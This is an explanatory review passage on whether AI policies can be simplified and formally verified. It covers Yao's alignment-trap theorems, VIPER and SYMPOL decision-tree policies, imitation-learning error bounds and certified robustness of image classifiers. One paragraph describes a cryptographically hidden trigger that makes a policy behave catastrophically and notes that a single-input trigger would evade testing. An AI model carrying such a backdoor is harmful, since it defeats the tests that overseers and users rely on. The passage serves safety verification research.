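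These results support the claim that better understanding makes verification easier, which is a weaker version of the third premise. At a given proof length, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues also got tighter guarantees for networks that matched the explanation more closely. But they wrote the proofs by hand for a toy task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes using explanations that a program learns automatically. On a small story-writing model, this method gave meaningful guarantees for single layers but none for the whole model.

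Such programs often produce a readable substitute for part of a network, and a proof about the substitute covers the network only if the two match. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used formal verification to prove a limit on how far the two can differ when a sentence is reworded. Retraining the substitute for one layer of the language model GPT-2 lowered this limit by about 90%. Yet for only two or three of the 20 most active features in a sentence's explanation could they prove that the feature stays in the top 20 under rewording. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases. Their verifier can't yet handle the full model.

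### Whether safe policies are too rare to find

Yao (*The Alignment Trap*, 2025) argues that such obstacles are insurmountable for highly capable AI. According to Yao, safe policies are such a tiny share of all policies that training won't find one, and the work needed to verify a system grows exponentially with its *expressiveness*, roughly the range of behaviours it can represent. If this is right, restricting AI to verifiable systems means giving up most of its capability.

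One theorem about rarity assumes that exactly one policy is safe. Ten yes-or-no inputs produce 1,024 possible situations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies that choose between two actions. If only one is safe, that is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. But safety rules usually forbid some actions and leave other choices open. If one action is dangerous in 24 of the situations and both are acceptable in the other 1,000, then 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies are safe, or about one in 17 million.

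According to another theorem, the safe settings of a network's weights have zero volume, just as a line has no area. The proof relies on the idea that a tiny change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe. This is false for a network with some safety margin. For example, suppose a controller outputs wx + b, where x is between 0 and 1, and only outputs above 1 are unsafe. Every choice of w and b between −0.4 and 0.4 is safe, and these choices fill a square, which has nonzero area.

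Yao extends the zero-volume claim to policies with a small error rate, but Yao's simulation contradicts this. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 0.372% had a hazard probability below the 1% safety threshold. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 random policies has about a 98% chance of including at least one below the threshold.

The claim that training can't reach the safe policies depends on an explicit assumption that training paths miss very thin sets. This is plausible for paths unrelated to safety, but training can also be directed towards a thin set. For example, minimising w² + b² step by step leads from any starting point towards the single point where both are zero, which a random path would almost certainly miss.

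Even if only a tiny share of policies are safe, that is weak evidence that a safe one is hard to find, because people design or train policies rather than drawing them at random. In the earlier measurements, near-optimal trees were also a tiny share of their class, yet ordinary software easily found accurate ones.

Yao's theorem on verification is better supported. It uses the link between policies and logic described above. One can build a policy that is safe exactly when a given formula is always true, so a fast general method for checking policies would also quickly determine whether any such formula is always true. But this shows only that some policies are hard to check. A regulator can reject any policy that comes without a proof of safety, which gives developers a reason to build policies that are easy to verify. Yao lists limiting expressiveness in this way as one of three options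 for AI development.

The theorem also covers only error tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of yes-or-no inputs. This limit falls as m grows, from about one in a billion for 30 inputs, where a computer can try every combination, to 8 × 10⁻³¹ for 100 inputs. Yao expects society to demand at most one failure in a billion and argues that this falls in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system, but it is far above the limit for a system with 100 inputs. Three billion random tests of that system without a failure would give 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a billion, provided the tests resemble real use. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of statistical evidence, though it isn't a proof.

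Yao also describes a hidden trigger, protected by cryptography, that makes a policy behave catastrophically. Yao's trigger fires on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would reveal it 99.9% of the time. A trigger that fires on a single secret input would be much more dangerous, because tests would almost never find it. Requiring a proof of safety would exclude a policy with such a trigger, since no valid proof exists for it, but would also exclude safe policies that nobody manages to prove safe.

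### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the stated property and the stated model of the world. Suppose a developer proves that a car travelling at up to 20 metres per second can always brake to a halt within 30 metres. The braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, g is gravity and μ measures the grip of the tyres. With μ = 0.7, typical of a dry road, the car stops in 29 metres. On ice, with μ = 0.1, it needs 204 metres, so the proof doesn't apply there even though it contains no error.

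Yao's objection about specifications is stronger than the rarity theorems. Nobody has a complete formal definition of "avoid harm" or "respect cultural values", so nobody can prove that a system meets such a requirement. Narrower proofs, such as a proof that a system stays within a speed or dosage limit, can still help prevent accidents. But a system can satisfy every specified property and still cause harm that nobody thought to rule out.

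Readability helps with this problem where proof alone doesn't. Nobody is likely to require that an income model have no dip for capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, but a person who looks at the curve can notice the dip and ask about it. A program can confirm the maximum dose in the billion-row dosing table, but a strange entry below that maximum could go unnoticed for years.

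## Simple policies for sequential decisions

The gaps measured on loans, patients and photographs all concern separate predictions, so they may not carry over to policies that act repeatedly. A controller's wrong action changes the next situation, whereas a lender's wrong prediction about one borrower doesn't change who applies next. For example, if a self-driving car drifts towards the kerb, its cameras show a view of the road that a good driver would rarely have.

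### How small errors add up

Suppose a policy departs from the good action 1% of the time, independently at each step. As a predictor of the good action, it is 99% accurate. Over 100 steps, it departs at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The harm from a policy's mistakes depends on whether the system can recover. Over 100 steps with a 1% chance of error at each, the policy loses one step on average if each mistake spoils only its own step, but about 37 if the first mistake also spoils everything afterwards, as when a walking robot falls over. At an error rate of 0.1%, the robot loses about 4.9 steps out of 100 but 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss.

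Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give general bounds for *imitation learning*, in which a pupil policy learns to copy a teacher, such as a human driver or a trained network. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If the pupil disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states that the teacher visits, then

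total cost of pupil ≤ total cost of teacher + T²ε.

Over T steps with error rate ε, the imitating policy makes about εT mistakes, and each can spoil up to T steps. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound allows all 100 steps to be lost. On some problems the loss does grow in proportion to T².

A better bound holds if ε is instead the rate of disagreement in the states that the pupil itself reaches. Suppose also that a single mistake costs at most u if the teacher takes over afterwards. Then

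total cost of pupil ≤ total cost of teacher + uTε.

With u = 2, the extra cost in the same example is at most 2. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm, DAgger, to keep ε low in the states the pupil itself reaches. It lets the pupil act, records what the teacher would have done in each state the pupil reached, adds these records to the training data and retrains the pupil. It repeats this cycle many times.

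The quadratic bound also weakens the existence theorems for simple models. Those theorems rely on smoothness, meaning that a number K limits how much the loss can differ between nearby models. For yes-or-no predictions, K is 1 on average. But if two policies disagree in a share d of states in a task of T steps, their average loss per step can differ by as much as T × d, so K can be as large as T. In a task of 1,000 steps with a tolerance of 0.02 per step, a simple policy is guaranteed to be good enough only if it disagrees with a good one in at most one state in 50,000. Where mistakes are easy to recover from, K is u regardless of the task's length.

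Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth is partly avoidable. They trained the pupil to give the teacher's actions a high probability, instead of just minimizing the number of disagreements. If the teacher always applies the same rule and the pupil's class contains it, the expected loss is at most about T × ln N / n, up to a constant factor, where T is the number of steps in the task, N is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of recorded demonstrations. For the 4.4 × 10²³ decision trees of depth up to four over 20 inputs, ln N is about 54. With 5,000 demonstrations of a 100-step task, the expected loss would be at most about one step, up to the same constant factor.

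However, a class of small trees will rarely contain a neural network's exact policy. The theorem therefore limits the performance lost by searching for a tree with few demonstrations, but not the performance lost because small trees can only approximate the network.

### VIPER

The best-known way to turn a trained network into a verifiable policy is VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018). It builds on DAgger.

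1. Train a neural network by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards. This network is the teacher. It also estimates the total future reward of each possible action.
2. Play several games, with the teacher in control in the first round and the latest tree in control after that. Record each state and the teacher's action there.
3. Weight each state by the estimated reward of the teacher's action minus that of the worst action.
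4. Draw a training set in which states with more weight appear more often, and fit a decision tree to it with CART.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree that does best.
6. Use a solver to prove or refute the property of interest.

The weights make a small tree fit the states where the choice of move matters most. Suppose that in the video game Pong, the best and worst moves are worth 20.0 and 19.9 points when the ball is far away. That state gets a weight of 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the moves might be worth 20 and 19, so that state gets a weight of 1, ten times as much. With these weights, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) for a perfect score in Pong, compared with 7,967 for plain DAgger.

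| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong, with seven variables | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simulated running robot (half-cheetah) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

In the first three tasks, both policies got the highest possible score, so restricting the policy to a tree did not lower the score. On the robot, the tree scored 4% less, and few people would get through its 769 nodes. A patient person could read the 127-node tree for Pong, which scored 20 out of 21.

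### What the proofs covered

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no formal model of the game, so they couldn't prove anything about winning. Instead, they chose five states and calculated how far the variables could change before the tree picked a different action. This took under three seconds per state. For a neural network playing the same game, a leading verifier took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

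Much stronger proofs were possible for the toy game, in which the paddle plays against a wall. The ball moves in straight lines and the tree compares numbers with thresholds, so linear equations and inequalities describe each step exactly. The solver checked whether a ball that starts in the top half of the screen always gets back there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies after each return, so a proof about 40 steps covers a game of any length.

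The solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and misses it, even though the tree had played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues found two ways to fix this, either adding a question at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle from eight units to nine. The solver proved that with either change, the tree never loses.

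The pole-balancing tree consists of a single test. Using a linear approximation of the physics, the solver proved that the tree keeps the pole within a set angle for the first ten steps of a 200-step game. A similar tree for holding the cart still was not stable, meaning that the system didn't settle at rest, and neither was the network that tree came from. Both still had perfect scores because the reward doesn't measure stability. To get a policy they could prove stable near the upright position, Bastani and colleagues had to train another tree with a classical control method as its teacher.

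### Training trees without a teacher

A small decision tree may copy a large network badly even if another tree of the same size would do well at the task. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) therefore trained the tree directly by reinforcement learning, using a method called SYMPOL, in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*.

Decision trees are hard to train with standard methods because a tree's output jumps when an input crosses a threshold. Standard training relies on measuring how a small change in each parameter affects the result, and a jump provides no useful measurement. SYMPOL keeps the jumps when the tree acts but replaces them with smooth slopes when calculating updates. A neural network estimates future rewards during training but isn't part of the final policy. The resulting trees averaged about 50 nodes.

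| Task | SYMPOL tree | Tree copied from a network, up to eight questions deep | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Driving up a hill | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −57 | −150 | 241 |

Trees perform nearly as well as the network on the first three tasks, but on the pendulum the copied tree scores 663 points lower. SYMPOL's tree belongs to the same class, since it is at most seven questions deep, and it scores 531 points higher than the copied tree. At least 80% of the copied tree's gap therefore comes from the search failing to find a better tree in that class.

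On the landing task, where 200 points count as success, no tree scores close to 200. This could be partly because landing depends on combinations of position, speed and angle, while each question in an ordinary tree tests one variable. Training difficulties probably also explain part of the gap, because a *soft* tree, which can combine all the variables in every question, still scored only −124.

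In small grid worlds, where the inputs are named objects in nearby cells, trees did about as well as networks or better. On one map with a gap in a field of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the network 0.760. Reading a tree for another map showed that it had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, but not to look for the goal, which was always in the same corner during training. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. Networks failed in the same way, but nobody could have seen this flaw by looking at their weights. Training with random positions fixed the problem, and the new tree was still readable.

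### Why learning a tree question by question fails

SYMPOL starts from a tree of fixed depth. Another approach lets the learner choose the number of questions. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, found that this fails even on a two-by-two grid where the agent has to reach the bottom-right cell. The best small tree for this task has one question, whether the agent is in the left column. If it is, the agent goes right, and otherwise it goes down.

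At each moment, the learner either queries its position or moves, and it can use only the query results it has received since its last move. A separate reward for queries controls the size of the tree. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, found the best tree in 3% of runs. When it had access to the exact position, it found the best policy in 50% of runs. Most failures were trees with no queries, which always move in the same direction.

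The problem is hidden information, since the learner can't tell the four cells apart before its first question. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on which cells the learner is usually in, and that depends on all its other choices, so improving one estimate can make the others wrong. Kohler and colleagues then tried a task in which the next state is random whatever the agent does, making it equivalent to ordinary classification. The same algorithms consistently found the best tree for this task. The difficulty therefore seems to arise because actions affect what happens next in control, unlike in prediction.

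Copying an optimal teacher can also miss a simple policy that is just as good on this grid. Of the 4⁴ = 256 policies, eight are optimal, because any action is fine in the goal cell and both "right" and "down" are good in the top-left cell. A tree with one question, and so two leaves, can represent only two of the eight. It can't copy a teacher that goes left in the goal cell, because that teacher uses three different actions. VIPER almost always found the best tree when the teacher broke ties at random, but did much worse when a fixed rule for ties favoured going left.

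Kohler and colleagues nevertheless recommend copying a teacher or fixing the tree's shape in advance. On the pole-balancing task, copying a teacher also did better than learning the tree one question at a time.

### Distilling policies into short programs

The widest comparison of simple policies is by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They trained about 40,000 policies to imitate neural networks on 16 tasks. The policies were weighted sums, decision trees of up to about 128 nodes, trees whose tests combine several variables, and very small networks. They rewrote the best ones as plain Python code to compare their length and running time. For example, one program for driving a car up a hill computes a weighted sum of position and speed for each of three actions and takes the action with the highest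 sum.

| Tasks | State variables | Policies trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 classic control tasks | 2–24 | about 35,000 | Almost always matched the network |
| 4 simulated robots | 8–17 | about 5,000 | Fell short on average, but some solved half-cheetah |
| 4 Atari games | 20–452 | about 400 | Fell short on average; some solved Pong, none solved Seaquest |

"Solving" a task is a weaker standard than matching the network, and for Pong it meant a score of 14 out of 21. The best form of policy varied by task. A tree gave the best balance of score and simplicity on Pong, and a small network did so on the spacecraft landing task.

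The number of state variables was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. Attempts to find a good simple policy failed on Seaquest, an Atari submarine game with 180 state variables and 18 possible actions. But the Atari games also got about a hundredth as many attempts as the classic tasks, so a good simple policy for Seaquest may still exist.

### Who supplies the variables

None of the trees or programs in these comparisons acts directly on pixels. VIPER's teacher played Pong from images, but the tree received seven numbers, including the ball's position and speed. The Atari games in the 2025 comparison also came with lists of objects and their positions.

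A decision tree can locate an object with far fewer tests if it receives the object's coordinates instead of raw pixels. Suppose a ball one pixel wide can be anywhere on a screen of 100 by 100 pixels. A tree that checks single pixels may need 9,999 tests to find it, because each negative result rules out only one position. If the tree receives the ball's two coordinates, 14 tests are enough, because each one can halve the remaining range.

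In a chemical plant, sensors already measure useful variables such as temperature and pressure. A car's cameras produce only pixels, so someone has to build a program that turns them into distances and speeds, usually a large neural network. A proof that the car brakes whenever an obstacle is within 30 metres gives little assurance if the network estimates the distance to that obstacle as 60 metres. The results for small trees on Pong are therefore evidence about choosing actions from variables, while the performance gaps in image recognition still apply to extracting those variables from pixels.

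### Proofs about one step and about many

A policy can be safe at every step and still cause an accident over a long run. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) therefore distinguishes stepwise from multi-step verification. A stepwise proof might show that a robot never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead. Tools for stepwise verification are fairly mature and don't need a model of the environment. A multi-step proof shows that no sequence of actions leads to a collision, and it does require a model of the environment.

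Multi-step proofs usually track a region that contains every state the system could have reached. This region has to be slightly too large to keep the calculation manageable. If each step makes it 10% larger than necessary and these excesses multiply, it is about 117 times as large as necessary after 50 steps. It then probably includes unsafe states that the policy can never reach, and the proof fails.

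Engineers can sometimes avoid this by finding a quantity, similar to energy, that the policy reduces at every step. Checking one step from every state then covers all later steps. These methods give strong guarantees but need extra assumptions about the environment. Marzari and colleagues note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks and remains hard for policies with memory, teams of agents and transformers.

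Simpler policies make multi-step proofs easier. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026), Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues tested networks whose hidden units are "and" and "or" conditions on yes-or-no facts. They trained these formula networks to copy ordinary networks on 26 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks or driving a truck on icy roads. Some were trained to copy only the ordinary network's choice of action, and others to copy its scores for all the actions.

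| Policy | Runs that reach the goal | Runs that fail | Tasks proved safe | Tasks found unsafe | No answer in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Formula network, copies choices | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula network, copies scores | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

The formula networks that copied choices performed about as well as their teachers, and the verifier reached an answer on 12 tasks instead of five. But the answer was usually that the policy was unsafe, and the verifier proved no more policies safe for either version than for the ordinary networks. Many of the teachers were unsafe too. Putrich and colleagues found unsafe runs by sampling on 18 of the 21 tasks without an answer. Verification is still useful because a developer who knows about a flaw can try to repair it, as with the toy version of Pong.

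The choice of variables also affected verification. The average rule for the networks that copied choices shrank from 47 conditions to six when the inputs were conditions from the task's formal model, such as "x = y + 1", instead of one input for each value of each variable. The verifier also ran out of time on five fewer tasks.

### The Rashomon effect for policies

If many policies are near-optimal, some of them may be simple, as with predictive models. In December 2025, Gross and colleagues applied the Rashomon effect to sequential decisions, but their definition does not address whether simple near-optimal policies exist. It requires policies trained on the same data to behave identically in the modelled environment while differing internally, for example in which inputs most affect their choices.

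One study simulated a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The researchers computed an optimal policy, trained 100 neural networks to copy it, and used a model checker to compare the networks' behaviour exactly. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always finished the five jobs, although many ranked the inputs differently in importance. When the task was changed to seven jobs, the chance of finishing ranged from 0% to 100% among five of these 82 networks.

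They then built a *permissive policy*, which allows any action that at least one of the five networks would choose. This cut the number of states to check by 91%, from 72,064 to 6,209. The smaller model still contained a policy that always finishes ten jobs. A set of good policies can therefore reduce the work of verification, although someone still has to choose the right action wherever the permissive policy allows several.

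The figure of 82 out of 100 shows how often training successfully copied one particular policy. The experiment doesn't measure how many near-optimal policies exist, because the definition excludes policies that take a different but equally short route and policies that earn 1% less. All the policies are neural networks, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a simple policy would do as well.

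With expected reward in place of loss, the Rashomon ratio on the two-by-two grid is 8/256, or about 3%, at zero tolerance. Larger tasks can have a huge number of optimal policies, because the number of optimal actions in each state multiplies across states. If two actions are optimal in each of 50 states, there are at least 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, optimal policies. But as the grid shows, only some of them may fit into a small tree.

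### Inventory control

In inventory control, mathematicians have proved that very simple policies are optimal or nearly so. A shop has to decide each day how much to order, and both storing leftover stock and running out cost money. Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that, under standard assumptions about costs, the best policy needs only two numbers if customers will wait for late goods. When stock on hand and on order, minus what customers are waiting for, falls below the lower number, the shop orders enough to bring it up to the higher one.

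The problem is much harder if customers leave when the shelf is empty. The best order size then depends on the current stock and on every outstanding order. With ten possible order sizes and a delivery time of 30 days, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of outstanding orders.

Simple rules are still near-optimal in two limits. Huh, Janakiraman and colleagues proved in 2009 that, under mild conditions, ordering up to a fixed level approaches the optimum as a lost sale becomes very expensive compared with storage. The shop then rarely runs out, so it hardly matters whether customers would have waited. Goldberg, Katz-Rogozhnikov and colleagues proved in 2016 that ordering the same amount every day without looking at the stock, an even simpler rule, approaches the optimum as the delivery time grows. When an order arrives after months of random demand, today's stock barely helps predict what the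 shop will need by then.

Suppose a shop's daily demand is exponentially distributed with a mean of 90 units, storage costs $1 per unit per night, and each lost sale costs $4. If the shop orders the same amount every day, the best amount is 60 units. It then has an average of 60 units left over each night and loses an average of 30 sales a day, which costs $60 + $120 = $180 a day whatever the delivery time. With instant delivery, the best possible policy costs about $145 a day, and slower delivery can't lower that cost. The constant order therefore costs at most about 24% more than the best policy, and the gap shrinks towards zero as the delivery time grows.

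Simple rules can work so well here partly because the effects of mistakes fade. If the shop orders too much, customers eventually buy the surplus, so a single bad order does limited damage, unlike a robot's fall. The theorems also assume that the pattern of demand stays the same. If demand changed suddenly, a shop that kept ordering 60 units every day could lose far more than 24%.

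## The accuracy cost of neural networks trained to be certified

Another way to get a verifiable system is to keep the neural network but train it so that proofs about it succeed. Researchers have studied this mostly with image classifiers, which often give a wrong answer after tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture. They try to prove *robustness*, meaning that no change up to a stated size alters the answer. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that are both classified correctly and proved robust.

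Two ways of limiting the change are common. A *per-pixel limit* applies to each number in the picture separately. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a limit of 2/255 allows every number to change by up to two levels. A *total limit* applies to the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. A limit of 36/255 allows one number to change by 36 levels, or all 3,072 numbers in a small photograph to change by about 0.65 levels each.

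### Passing intervals through the layers

The simplest method replaces each input with the interval of values it could take and calculates the interval of possible outputs, layer by layer. Suppose a network has inputs x = 0.6 and y = 0.2 and answers "yes" if its score is above zero. One unit computes x − y, another computes x + y, and the score is 0.75 plus the first result minus the second, which equals 0.35.

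| | Each input moves by up to 0.05 | Each input moves by up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| y | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| x − y | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| x + y | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Score, from the intervals | 0.15 to 0.55 | −0.05 to 0.75 |
| Score, true range | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.55 |

For changes of up to 0.05, the intervals prove that the answer stays "yes". For changes of up to 0.1, the true score never falls below 0.15, but the proof fails because the calculation combines the lowest x − y, which requires x = 0.5, with the highest x + y, which requires x = 0.7. A verifier can fix this by treating x below 0.6 and x above 0.6 as separate cases, which raises the calculated minimum score to 0.05 in both. With enough cases, it can settle any such question, but the problem is NP-complete, so the number of cases can become enormous.

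*Certified training* uses the intervals while the network is learning. The training program calculates the worst score the intervals allow and adjusts the weights until even that score gives the right answer. Tighter bounds than intervals exist, but networks trained with them do worse. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to the tighter bounds being harder to optimise.

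Training on intervals alone lowers ordinary accuracy a lot, so newer methods minimise a mixture:

(1 − α) × loss on an attacked image + α × worst-case loss from the intervals.

The attacked image comes from a search for a small change that misleads the network. As Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

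### Limiting how fast the output can change

A *Lipschitz network* has a known limit K on how fast its output can change. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their scores differ by at most K × d. With K = 1 and a score of 0.3, no change to the input with a total size below 0.3 can push the score past zero, so running the network once gives the guarantee.

K is hard to keep small because the limit for the whole network is the product of the limits for its layers. Ten layers with a limit of 2 each give K = 1,024, and the guaranteed distance falls from 0.3 to 0.0003. Designers therefore use layers that only rotate or reflect their inputs, which leaves all distances unchanged. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents networks of this kind with up to two billion parameters. These networks combine information from neighbouring parts of a picture by shifting some of the numbers sideways,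 which also preserves distances.

### Voting over noisy copies

*Randomised smoothing* makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the answers stay the same. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that no change with a total size below σ × z(p) can change the most common answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of all possible noisy copies that get the most common answer, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 97.7%, the guaranteed size is about 1.

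Nobody can run every possible noisy copy, so p has to be estimated from a sample, and the guarantee holds only with, say, 99.9% confidence. Intervals and Lipschitz limits give deterministic guarantees, which have no such chance of error. Smoothing works with any network, but using 1,000 noisy copies for each answer takes 1,000 times as much computing.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The usual tests are CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet. Among recent results with deterministic guarantees, Hu and colleagues hold the records for limits on the total change to an image. For limits on the change to each pixel, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracy at 2/255, and Melis and colleagues list the highest at 8/255, from a Lipschitz network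 called SortNet. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tested interval methods on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

For comparison, an uncertified network had already reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 by 2020, and another had reached 91.0% on full-size ImageNet by 2022.

| Pictures | Limit on the change | Certified accuracy | Same network's ordinary accuracy | Uncertified network |
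|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per pixel | 66.0% | 83.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 40.4% | 54.8% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 in total | 81.7% | 92.7% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, shrunk | 1/255 per pixel | 14.1% | 28.6% | 91.0% (full size) |
| ImageNet | 36/255 in total | 41.2% | 57.0% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 in total | 22.4% | 41.0% | 91.0% |

In the best case, certified training lowers ordinary accuracy by about seven points. On ImageNet the drop is at least 34 points, even though the guarantee covers only tiny changes to the image. A full-size image has about 150,000 numbers, so a total limit of 36/255, spread evenly, lets each number change by less than a tenth of a brightness level.

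Statistical guarantees reduce accuracy much less. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported in 2022 that randomised smoothing gave a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet under a total limit of 0.5, which is 30 percentage points above the record for deterministic guarantees, for changes three and a half times as large. They used large networks that others had already trained, so not all of the difference comes from the type of guarantee. But a regulator who accepts 99.9% confidence instead of certainty can evidently allow much more accurate classifiers.

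### Whether the gap is closing

Certified and ordinary accuracy have both risen steadily under total limits. In Hu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 36/255 and no extra training data, the best certified accuracy rose from 62.6% for a 2021 method to 73.2% for their own. Ordinary accuracy was 76.3% for the 2021 network and 85.0% for theirs.

When the limit is on how much each pixel can change, certified accuracy has improved more for small changes than for large ones. At a limit of 2/255, training on intervals alone gives a certified accuracy of 56.0%, ten percentage points below the current best. At 8/255 it gives 35.3%, compared with 35.8% for the best newer interval method in Melis and colleagues' comparison.

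Some of the apparent progress also comes from better tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that researchers usually publish one setting for each method, although every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched each method's settings with the same budget and often found better results than the published ones. In this fairer comparison, recent advances were much smaller than earlier papers suggested, particularly for larger changes to the input.

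Hu and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of a 256-million-parameter network from 73.2% to 79.2% by adding pictures from an image generator to the CIFAR-10 training set. Doubling the network's size as well raised it to 81.7%. Without the generated pictures, making the network larger raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, because the network overfitted.

Making networks larger, without other changes, helps less. Doubling a network from one billion to two billion parameters raised its certified accuracy on ImageNet from 40.3% to 41.2%. If every doubling added 0.9 points, reaching 60% would take 21 more doublings, or a network about two million times as large. In tests on 400 ImageNet categories, ordinary accuracy also rose faster than certified accuracy as the networks grew. More data or better designs could change this trend, but larger networks of the current design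 are very unlikely to close the gap.

### Robustness without a proof

A certified network loses accuracy because it has to resist small changes and because a verifier has to be able to prove that it does. *Adversarial training* can separate these two causes, since it trains a network on attacked images without trying to help a verifier. De Palma trained such networks on CIFAR-10, then used them as teachers for certified networks with the same seven-layer design. He measured certified accuracy on the first 500 test images.

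| Per-pixel limit | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Right under strong attacks | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

At 2/255, ordinary accuracy falls by about 11 points from the best uncertified network (99.5%) to the adversarially trained one, and by another seven from there to the certified one. At 8/255, the two drops are 21 and 23 points. The first drop overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best uncertified network was much larger and was trained on many more images. The second drop is a better measure of the accuracy lost to provability, because the two networks have the same design.

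The adversarially trained networks have almost no certified accuracy because the verifier ran out of time, not because it found successful attacks. At 2/255 the network withstood strong attacks on 73.3% of the images, but for nearly all of these, nobody knows whether a better attack would succeed.

Some of the loss arises because training doesn't find the best network the design allows. Learning from a robust teacher raised the certified network's ordinary accuracy at 2/255 from 79.8% to 81.6%, and its certified accuracy by about a point, without changing its design. At 8/255 the teacher didn't clearly improve certified accuracy, and De Palma suspects that networks of on-off units have a fundamental limit there. SortNet's higher score supports this, since its units work differently. Part of the loss at 8/255 may therefore come from limits on what the usual kind of network can represent.

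Limited computing also lowers certified accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report on a second, wider network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its ordinary accuracy is higher than that of the network in the earlier table (85.4% instead of 83.5%), but its certified accuracy is lower (60.3% instead of 66.0%). The verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 14.3% of the images. If the network is robust on all of those, its certified accuracy would be 74.6% with unlimited computing.

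### Aircraft collision avoidance

Certification is easier when a network has few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. Its five possible outputs are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the original design stores its advice in lookup tables of more than two gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, which together take up about three megabytes, to imitate the tables. Each network has five inputs and 300 units.

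The standard test has ten properties. For example, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Verifiers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs completed all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47.

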